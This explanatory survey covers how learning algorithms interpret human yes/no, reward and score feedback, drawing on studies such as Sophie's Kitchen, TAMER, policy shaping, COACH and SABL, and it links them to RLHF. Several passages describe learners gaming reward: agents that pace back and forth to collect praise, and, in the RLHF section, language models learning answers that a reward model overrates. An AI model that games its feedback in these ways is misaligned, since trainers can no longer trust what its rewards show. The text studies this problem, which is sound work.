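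The learner could also reduce the number of queries by proposing a set that isn't on its list. It decides whether to include each item by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample is an item the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the candidates, and the learner needs only log₂ *N* queries. When each candidate is a single email, the majority votes against every email, so the learner proposes that the user wants none. The only possible counterexample is the email the user does want. But the result of a majority vote may not make sense to show anyone. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking, where a vote on each pair of items can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

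Angluin compares a counterexample with a bare "no" most clearly for rules made of alternatives. Suppose a user will send any email that both gives a date and apologises, or that both thanks the client and mentions the invoice. There may be many such combinations, but none requires a feature to be absent. The learner starts by proposing that the user would send nothing, and the user replies with an email they would send. The learner then removes the email's features one at a time, asking each time whether the user would still send it, and puts back any feature whose removal gets a no. The remaining features are one of the user's combinations, so the learner adds that combination to its rule and proposes the new rule.

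If the user answers each wrong rule with a counterexample, a learner working with 40 features and 21 combinations needs at most 22 proposed rules and 840 yes/no questions about individual emails. Angluin proves that if the user answers each wrong rule with only "no", some rules of this size require at least 1,048,575 queries, even though the learner can still ask about individual emails. Nearly all the user's replies in the faster method are still a yes or a no, but they are much more useful because each counterexample gives the learner an acceptable email to start from.

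Braverman and colleagues also study the case where users flag an answer as wrong without giving the right one, as they often do with chatbots. If each item has *k* possible labels, the number of rounds can grow by a factor of about *k* log *k*, and for some problems no method avoids this. With two labels there is no increase, because "wrong" identifies the right one. A similar result holds for a learner that labels a stream of items and aims to make few mistakes. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, show that if some rule on its list fits perfectly, the learner makes at most 8*k* log *k* times as many mistakes when told only whether each label was right as it does when told the right label. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) lowers the factor to a constant multiple of *k* for learners that make random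 choices.

### Choosing questions, and coping with wrong answers

Generalized binary search is a way to choose yes/no questions without a list of independent features, which few real tasks provide. Nowak (2009) describes the method in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses, asks the question that divides them most evenly, drops every hypothesis that predicted the other answer, and repeats. Finding the shortest series of questions is computationally intractable in general, but Nowak proves that this method often comes within a constant factor of log₂ *N* questions, where *N* is the number of hypotheses.

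The main condition is that there is some mix of questions to which every hypothesis predicts a fair share of both yeses and noes. Questions about whole drafts fail this condition badly, because each version of the email predicts a "no" to 1,023 of the 1,024 drafts. A designer who can get only a click from users may therefore still gain a lot by changing the question.

Wrong answers make all of this more expensive. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only 35%. A learner that permanently drops hypotheses would end up with the wrong email the other 65% of the time. It could ask each question several times and go with the majority, but Nowak shows that it is more efficient to give each hypothesis a weight and update it after every answer:

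$$p_{n+1}(h) \;\propto\; p_n(h)\times\begin{cases}1-\beta & \text{if } h \text{ predicted the answer}\\ \beta & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

Here β is a number below ½ but above the user's error rate. A mistaken click lowers the weight of the right version, but later answers can raise it again.

The cost rises steeply with the error rate. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, cite a result by Alfréd Rényi: if each answer is wrong with probability *p*, finding one of *n* items takes about

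$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-h(p)}$$

answers when *n* is large. For 1,024 versions, that works out at roughly 19 answers if the user is wrong 10% of the time, 36 at 20% and 84 at 30%. At 50% the answers are worthless.

If the user makes only a few mistakes, the learner can catch them with few extra questions. Suppose it is looking for a delivery date by asking whether the date falls before or after a given day. The user wants 3 March but mistakenly answers "after the 15th". From then on, the truthful answer to every question is "earlier". A long run of identical answers is unlikely if each question splits the remaining dates evenly, so the learner goes back and checks. Allowing for up to *k* wrong answers this way takes about *k* log₂ log₂ *n* extra questions, where *n* is the number of possible dates. When *n* is 1,024, that is three or four extra questions per mistake. Asking every question three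 times to guard against a single mistake would add 20.

Nowak's guarantees assume that errors are independent each time a question is repeated. That is reasonable for misclicks, but a user who misunderstands the word "formal" will probably give the same wrong answer every time. The guarantees also assume a fixed target, but the people who tried EvalGen changed their criteria.

### What the learner already knows

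These counts assume that every version is equally likely at the start. A language model trained on millions of emails can start with much better guesses. Suppose it gives one version a 70% chance of being right and another 20%, and spreads the last 10% evenly over the other 1,022. If it writes the most likely version and the user rejects it, the second version's chance rises from 20% to 67%, which makes it the clear one to try next. That rejection carries 1.7 bits, compared with 0.0014 bits when all the versions were equally likely. This may be part of why language models can sometimes fix their code after being told only that it failed.

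Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, set out the general rule. If the learner knows how likely each possibility is, the best series of yes/no questions takes on average between *H* and *H* + 1 answers, where

$$H = \sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(x)}$$

and π(*x*) is the probability of possibility *x*. With 1,024 equally likely versions, *H* is 10. With the model's guesses, it is about 2.2.

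The number of tries varies widely between users, however. If the learner offers only whole drafts, in order of likelihood, nine users in ten get the right email within two tries, but the rest need more than 500 on average. It would be better for the learner to offer its two most likely drafts and, if the user rejects both, ask about the features one by one. The remaining tenth of users would then finish after twelve answers, and the average over all users would be 2.3. So a plain accept or reject works well when the model already gives a high probability to what the user wants, and very badly otherwise.

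The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how useful the answer is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among *N* finished candidates conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about the chooser's standard, but adds that even a few bits can come with a large difference in score. A user who picks the best of eight drafts supplies at most three bits, yet that draft may be far better than the average one.

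Prior knowledge can also be wrong. If the model gives the right version too low a probability, the user has to give extra answers to correct it. If the right version isn't on the list at all, the learner may confidently settle on a wrong one. Nowak suggests a safeguard that splits the questions into three equal batches. The learner uses one batch for its usual search and another for random questions, and picks the hypothesis that does best on each. It uses the last batch for questions where those two hypotheses disagree. This finds a hypothesis close to the best on the list, but it doesn't help the user who would rather phone the client, because all 1,024 versions are wrong for that user. A learner that only gets a yes or a no to whole drafts can't be sure of this until it has tried every version.

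## Sophie's Kitchen: people who taught a simulated robot with rewards alone

People often use a reward to tell the learner something other than whether its last action was good, such as "use the bowl next" or "keep trying". We overlook this when we count the bits in a yes or no, because we assume that the person is judging that action.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) observed this when they asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. One way of doing this takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about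 10,000 possible states, each with two to seven available actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give Sophie a reward of −1 and restart the round.

The players could teach Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and +1, which they could do at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was about that object. They played for as long as they wanted, and all but one succeeded in teaching the task. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so they weren't complete novices.

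Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The learning rate α, set at 0.3, controls how much each update changes the estimate, and the discount γ, set at 0.75, makes later rewards count for less. Sophie picks at random among the actions with the highest estimates. If every estimate starts at zero, a reward of +1 raises the estimate for the last action to 0.3. A reward of 1 for a finished cake is discounted to about 0.0004 at the first of 28 steps, so rewards for earlier steps can help a great deal.

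### Rewards for a bowl that Sophie had not touched

The update always credits the action Sophie has just taken, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No useful step ends with either object empty on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these players were telling Sophie what to pick up next. Many players confirmed this in interviews, although others said they hadn't understood what a reward for an object meant. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

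Suppose Sophie turns from the table to the shelf, and a player clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to mean "pick that up". The algorithm ignores the click on the bowl, which the game recorded only for the researchers, and raises the estimate for turning to the shelf from 0 to 0.3. The estimate for picking up the bowl doesn't change, so Sophie is no more likely to pick it up when at the shelf.

The game may have encouraged this mistake by letting players click on objects, which looks like pointing. But in ordinary life, people also react to what others are about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the example of a child and a dog scolded before they have done anything wrong, because an onlooker can see what they intend. It therefore adapts TAMER, a later algorithm that models the trainer's feedback, to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones.

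### Encouragement

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of their sessions, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement can't explain the imbalance. Several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, or may have given up on negative rewards because they seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent usually doesn't react immediately to a negative reward.

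The algorithm has no separate category for encouragement, so it treats "keep trying" as evidence that the last action was good. A player who gave +0.5 after every action could teach Sophie to avoid finishing the cake. The game deducts 0.04 per step, so each encouraged action is worth 0.46. If Sophie picks up the spoon and puts it down again forever, the total, with later rewards discounted, is

$$\frac{0.46}{1-0.75} = 1.84$$

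If finishing the cake earns a single reward of 1 and ends the round, the robot does better to keep playing with the spoon for praise. Few people would keep praising this for long, but weaker versions of the loop could still slow learning. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) call such loops positive reward circuits in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*.

They also found the bias when people could give only a strict yes or no. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, and pressed one key for good and another for bad as the robot worked. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, but the ratio of positive to negative presses averaged 1.7 when the robot had a plain face and 2.7 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Some of the praise may have been deserved, since a failed attempt can include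 good movements. But the robot was not learning, so the bias can't have been a response to its progress.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast two accounts of what people do when they teach with rewards. People may strengthen or weaken behaviour directly, or they may signal what they want to a learner that reasons about their aims. The players who rewarded the empty bowl were clearly signalling what they wanted, but Q-learning is designed to learn from direct reinforcement.

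### Teachers who adapted to Sophie

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to lose interest and send fewer. The average for the whole session was 0.77, and by the third quarter many players were sending about one reward per action or more. Players said they had realised at some point that their feedback was helping. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, which is accurate, because the results of Q-learning tend to become visible only when the agent starts a new round.

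These players were putting in more effort because they had worked out how Sophie learned. That effort would have helped more at the start, when Sophie was choosing almost at random. The algorithm also treats silence the same way whether a player is unimpressed or waiting to see what happens. If a player praises an action with +1 and says nothing the next time, the second update uses the game's own reward of −0.04. Unless something good has followed the action, its estimated value falls from 0.3 to about 0.2, as if the player had mildly criticized it.

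Players also adapted in a way that made their feedback less informative. Many attached rewards to objects early in the session but later stopped, and told the researchers that these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm treated a reward attached to an object, such as the bowl, exactly like any other. A designer who looked only at the end of the sessions might have concluded that people were not interested in pointing at objects.

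### Separating advice from praise, and acting on a "no"

In follow-up experiments, Thomaz (*Socially Guided Machine Learning*, 2006) gave players a separate way to point at objects. Before each action, Sophie waited 1.5 seconds. If the player right-clicked on an object during that time, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it. Rewards worked as before.

At the start of a round, Sophie faces the shelf and has seven options: pick up one of the five objects, turn left, or turn right. Untaught, Sophie has a 1 in 7 chance of choosing the bowl. If the player wants the bowl, a right-click makes that choice certain, which supplies log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. If Sophie instead picked an action at random and the player answered only yes or no, the answer would supply about 0.6 bits on average.

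Thomaz also changed what Sophie did after criticism. Praise for an action mostly means that Sophie should do it again. Thomaz and colleagues argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that criticism is also about what Sophie should do next. A player who objects when Sophie picks up the eggs probably wants Sophie to put them down, but ordinary Q-learning only makes Sophie less likely to pick them up in that state again. In the new version, a reward below −0.25 also made Sophie reverse the last action where possible, by putting down what it had picked up, picking up what it had put down or turning back. Using one object on another, such as adding flour to the bowl, couldn't be undone.

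The averages for players without special training were:

| | Rewards only | With guidance | Rewards only, simpler kitchen | With undo, simpler kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in failure | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failures before the first cake | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

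Guidance cut the number of actions by 55%. Thomaz recruited additional people for the guided version, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the effect is large, and it clearly came from the right-clicks, which kept Sophie among the states that lead to a cake. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a later experiment in which people watched a physical robot by webcam. Guidance again shortened learning, and it helped more when the robot had more possible states to explore.

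The undo experiment had 97 online players and a shorter recipe with no bowl or spoon. Undo reduced failures by 37%, but the 12% drop in total actions was not statistically significant. The players sent the same kind of reward as before, so the improvement came from the program's sensible assumption that a "no" meant they wanted the last action undone.

That assumption doesn't suit every task. Thomaz programmed Leonardo, a physical robot that learned to press coloured buttons, to treat "not quite" as a sign that the job was unfinished. It stayed where it was and waited for the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps. If Leonardo had pressed two of three buttons correctly, undoing the last press would have reversed a correct step. Neither robot can tell from the "no" alone whether the teacher wants it to go back or carry on, so the designer has to decide in advance.

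Another change let players see when Sophie needed help. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at each object it was considering. The share of guidance given when Sophie had three or more equally good options rose from 36% to 48%, while the share given when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (Cases with exactly three options count in both groups.) Players evidently gave more of their advice when it was useful. But Sophie also paused longer when it had more objects to look at, while the comparison version always waited the same time. Some of the effect may therefore have come from players having longer to click.

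### A second kitchen, with less success

The original study was small, and its players knew more than most people about machine learning. For *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the full kitchen and tested it on 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Their version included guidance, undo and Sophie's glances, yet only 12.5% of the participants taught Sophie the whole task.

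Senft and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to people failing to reward correct actions consistently. Their learning algorithm also meant that these lapses did more harm. In the original game, an action that nobody praised could still gain value from a good result later, through the γ term in the update. Senft and colleagues removed that term's effect so that anything Sophie learned would come directly from the teacher. A player therefore had to reward nearly every step of the recipe. The low success rate is thus poor evidence about the original game, but it shows how badly a learner can do when it depends on people to praise every correct step.

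The same people did much better with a system that let them choose Sophie's actions. Sophie looked at the object or place it would use next, and the person had two seconds to click on a different one. If they did nothing, Sophie went ahead and the program recorded a reward of +0.25. If they chose another action, the program recorded +0.5 for that action. By their last session with this system, more than half of the participants taught the whole task without any failures.

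Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred this system, and many said they liked having control. But it leaves Sophie with much less to work out, because she mostly learns to repeat the teacher's choices. The teacher also has to know the right next step, which isn't necessary for judging a finished cake.

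## TAMER and COACH: what an algorithm takes "good" and "bad" to mean

Sophie's algorithm treated every reward as something to collect. Other learners treat a person's "good" as an opinion to predict, as a vote on whether an action was right, or as a comparison with the learner's usual behavior. The same key press can therefore lead different learners to behave differently.

### Praise as something to collect

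Suppose someone is training a dog to walk four steps along a path and into a house. They give +1 for each step forward, including the last, and 0 for each step back. The round ends when the dog goes in. If the dog maximises reward, and each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth, going straight in is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 \approx 3.44$$

Stepping forward and back forever earns a reward on every other step:

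$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9^2} \approx 5.26$$

So the dog does better by pacing up and down outside. The trainer could stop this by subtracting more than 0.71 for each step back, or by giving more than 4.74 for going in. But a trainer who thinks of +1 as "yes, that way" has no reason to work out such numbers.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people create such loops. They showed 39 people a virtual garden of nine squares, where a path led around a flowerbed to a house. Each person watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). A dog that walked most of the way up the path, cut back through the flowerbed and returned to the start would have received a total of 1.20 on average. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

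The trainers thought dogs could look far enough ahead to exploit this. 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise than nothing.

People might still change their rewards once they saw a learner exploiting them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had 180 people train a dog that learned from their responses over ten rounds. Some dogs maximised reward. Others treated each response as evidence about the policy the trainer had in mind, π\*:

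$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, and *f*ᵢ is the response to action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ. This dog looks for the policy under which the trainer's responses are most likely, rather than trying to collect praise.

People could teach these dogs the whole task. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but people could not reliably get them to go into the house. Trainers did not cut their praise for the dogs that exploited it, and they gave slightly more to the dogs that planned ahead, which exploited it best. A simulated trainer that rewarded arrival and punished backward steps succeeded with every type of dog, so the task itself was teachable. Two more experiments of the same size, one with dogs that never acted at random and one with learners drawn as children, gave similar results.

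People do eventually reduce their praise. When a pre-programmed dog did the task perfectly for seven rounds in a row, people gave smaller rewards, until the loop was no longer clearly rewarding. But the dog had already mastered the task by then, and a dog that paces back and forth to collect praise may never master it.

Teachers have a good reason to use praise as a message. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to get praise, she has no reason to share when he is out of the room, but she may keep sharing without him if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile.

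But a learner that treats praise as a message can still draw the wrong conclusion. In the 2015 study, 17 of the 39 people praised almost any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house. A learner that took each "good" to mean "correct" would conclude that walking away from the house was correct too. These trainers may have meant to teach the dog to stay on the path first and go to the house later, but their praise doesn't indicate that a second lesson will follow.

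### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reaction

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids the pacing problem by ignoring future praise. As Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the program learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving feedback *h*, it moves the prediction some of the way towards it, then takes the action with the highest prediction:

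$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big), \qquad a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

With the trainer above, TAMER learns to predict 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it walks straight into the house. It doesn't need to add up later rewards, because the trainer has already considered where a step leads. A game's score may arrive long after the move that earned it, but an attentive person can judge the move within a second or so.

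TAMER also doesn't need to try actions at random in many tasks. If the trainer keeps criticising an action, the feedback TAMER predicts for it eventually falls below its prediction for another action, and TAMER tries that one instead. This depends on the trainer knowing that a better action exists. If nobody criticises a mediocre action, TAMER will keep taking it.

A trainer's reaction takes time, so in a fast game the program may have moved on before the key press arrives. TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds, an action that began *b* seconds before the press and ended *e* seconds before it gets the credit

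$$c = \int_e^b f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the program acts four times a second. Then a press of +1 gives 0.08 to the latest action, 0.42 to each of the two before it, and 0.08 to the one before those. If the trainer presses several times, the program adds up the credits for each action. Criticism is spread the same way, so a good action just before a bad one gets part of the blame.

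TAMER learned quickly. In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), a trained program cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested TAMER on a version of Super Mario, where it reached 120 points in 12 rounds. A standard reinforcement learner needed about 500 rounds to do as well. However, a more elaborate reinforcement learner reached a similar score in about 50 rounds and went on to 149, close to the best possible. The study's lead author trained TAMER, so its speed is weak evidence of what ordinary users could achieve.

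### Policy shaping: counting votes

TAMER uses the size of the trainer's feedback. Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses only whether each response was positive or negative. It treats each response as a judgment of whether the action was right, and assumes the trainer judges correctly with probability *C*.

Before any votes, the program gives an action a 50% chance of being right. If *C* is 0.8, a correct action is four times as likely as a wrong one to get a "right", so each such vote multiplies the odds by four. Each "wrong" divides them by four. If *d* is the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" votes, the probability that the action is right is

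$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With *C* = 0.8 and *d* = 2, this gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Five "right" votes and three "wrong" ones give the same probability as two "right" votes. If *C* is 0.5, the probability stays at 50% however many votes there are.

The program combines this with what it has learned from the task's own rewards by multiplying the two probabilities for each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose its own experience makes it choose left 20% of the time and right 80%. Two net votes for left, with none for right, raise left to 32%. If the trainer has also cast two net votes against right, left rises to 80%. The votes change which action the program picks but don't add to its rewards, so it can't collect more reward by pacing for praise.

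*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A program then used each person's votes while it learned over 1,000 games, with *C* set at 0.7. The researchers also tried a simulated trainer programmed with one strategy that always won.

| Source of the votes | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
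|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The human trainers did better than the simulated trainer because they accepted several ways of winning. The simulated trainer gave negative feedback on any move its own strategy would not have made, even if that move also led to a win. A user could cause the same problem for an email assistant by rejecting every draft that differed from the one they would have written.

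Like Nowak's guarantees, the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If a person wrongly believes that Pac-Man should always avoid a certain corridor and votes against entering it ten times, the program counts that one belief as ten pieces of evidence.

### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the feedback an action deserves in a given situation doesn't depend on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't give feedback this way. They asked people on a crowdsourcing site to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing certain squares. Trainers were told beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dogs cut across the forbidden squares,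 the alright dogs took a safe detour, and the good dogs took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received.

On a scale from −50 to +50, people's average response to the first step of that third round was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was the same in all three cases, but on average people rewarded it only when it was an improvement.

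MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Q* is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as usual, and *V* is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the best route is worth 10, the detour 5 and the forbidden route 0. The detour's advantage, *Q* − *V*, is then +5 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −5 for a good dog.

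The results only partly fit these predictions. The bad and good dogs got the predicted reactions. The alright dog should have had an average response near zero, but its average was the lowest of the three, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. Perhaps its trainers were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of criticism. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving, but weaker evidence for this formula.

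Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback *f* directly as an estimate of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)} = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This is the policy gradient, with the person's reaction as Ψ. Feedback of zero leaves the policy alone.

TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer praises a good action less than before. Suppose a robot running TAMER predicts feedback of +4 for staying still and +3 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer, now used to this, gives it only +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to +2.5, so the robot moves forward next time. In COACH, the same +1 makes staying still more likely.

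MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to train TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the ball and cylinder were both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

COACH learned five behaviours on that robot, each in under two minutes, including following the ball and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and used animal-training techniques that suit COACH. For one behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a special +4. An ordinary ±1 had half as much effect on actions about half a second earlier than on those it affected most, but the +4 affected actions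 going back minutes, so it reinforced the whole approach to the cylinder.

MacGlashan and colleagues made a fairer comparison in simulation. They tested three learners on a grid with a goal and a row of forbidden squares, running each learner 99 times with each of three simulated trainers.

| What the trainer's numbers meant | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square, otherwise 0 | Learned the task | Could fail to learn it | Did poorly |
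| Verdict on each step: also +1 for every correct step | Did poorly, because it found loops | Did best, by a small margin | Did well |
| Improvement: the advantage over current behaviour | Mostly struggled, and 14% of runs were still failing after 100 rounds | Did very badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

COACH did poorly with the task reward because this version credited only the latest action. It learned reasonable behaviour when the researchers applied feedback to earlier actions as well. Each learner did best with the type of feedback its designers had in mind, so we can't tell from these results which algorithm suits people best. But the results do show that a learner can fail badly by misreading feedback, even when the trainer makes no mistakes.

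### What silence means

A trainer who gives no feedback may approve, disapprove or be away. TAMER skips the update in this case, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged, which suits a trainer who has stopped praising a behaviour because the learner now does it reliably.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that silence often carries a message, but not the same one from everybody. They sorted trainers by when they responded at least half the time:

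| Strategy | Correct action | Wrong action | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Praise | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Their algorithm, SABL, treats silence as evidence. Let ε be the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ the chance that they stay silent when they think it was right, and μ⁻ the chance that they stay silent when they think it was wrong. Then

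$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 stays silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If the learner thought its action had an even chance of being right, silence should lower that chance to 18%. With a punishment-focused trainer, for whom the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ are swapped, silence should raise it to 82%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the learner can't infer anything from silence.

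People used SABL to train a virtual dog to chase rats that could appear in twelve places. The dog learned every correct response in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19% of sessions. One ignored silence, and the other counted it as zero.

SABL needs the trainer's habits as an input. A later version, I-SABL, infers them from situations in which explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear. If the trainer usually praises that action and says nothing about the others, silence probably means "wrong". In a second study, with dog trainers only, I-SABL learned every response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

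The Pac-Man study seems to show the opposite. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the program learned better when it treated silence as "good". This held even after the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were better than random, so a program that assumed they were all good would have had an advantage anyway. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest working out what silence means for each trainer separately.

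By the same reasoning, an email assistant should treat a week without complaints as stronger evidence that it is doing well if the user complains often than if the user never complains.

### Is a score better than a yes or no?

A score out of ten can carry more information than a yes or no, if the person uses the scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested this with 90 online workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Half rated each movement good or bad, and half rated it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, but the workers weren't told this.

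People who chose between good and bad gave the same answer both times for 76% of the clips. People who gave scores repeated the exact score for only 25%, but came within one point for 58% and within two points for 78%. Random scores would fall within two points of each other 40% of the time, while random good/bad answers would match 50% of the time. So the scores were not much noisier than the good/bad answers, and they took almost no extra time, with both sessions lasting about half an hour.

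The harder problem is that people use the scale differently. One person may give bad movements a 6 and good ones a 9, while another gives them a 2 and a 4. A program that subtracts 5 from every score would treat all of the first person's scores as praise and all of the second's as criticism.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER program on each person's ratings and tested it on the robot. Programs trained on scores with 5 subtracted did slightly worse on average than those trained on yes/no answers. They then sorted each person's scores into a higher and a lower group, treated these as yes and no, and gave more weight to scores that clearly belonged to one group. Programs trained this way beat the yes/no programs by an average of 4.2 points, on a scale that ran from −50 to 14.

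A score can therefore work better than a yes or no, but only if the learner first works out what the person's numbers mean. Working this out may be harder over longer periods. Even within half an hour, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores changed their pattern of ratings significantly between the two sets of clips, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave yes/no answers.

### From live trainers to reward models

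These systems are no longer used, although some of their ideas are. Researchers later combined TAMER and COACH with deep neural networks so that they could learn directly from screen images. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of TAMER that learned an Atari bowling game this way and came to play better than its trainers. But a person still had to watch the program and react as it played.

Christiano and colleagues had already found a less demanding method in 2017. They showed people two short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices and scored the rest of the program's behaviour, so people needed to judge as little as 1% of its actions. This method became the basis of RLHF.

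Like TAMER's *Ĥ*, the reward model in RLHF predicts how a person would react. TAMER only picks the action with the best predicted immediate reaction, whereas RLHF trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward. Language models usually get one score for a finished answer, so they can't collect praise repeatedly, as an agent might by pacing back and forth. But they can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

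Training software still uses COACH's idea when it subtracts a baseline from rewards, so that each reward measures how much better or worse than usual an output is. COACH, however, assumes that the person giving feedback has already made this comparison. If people do judge outputs against what they have come to expect, a product's approval rate could stay flat while its answers improve, because its users' standards have risen too.

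## Cursor: code suggestions trained on users' acceptances and rejections

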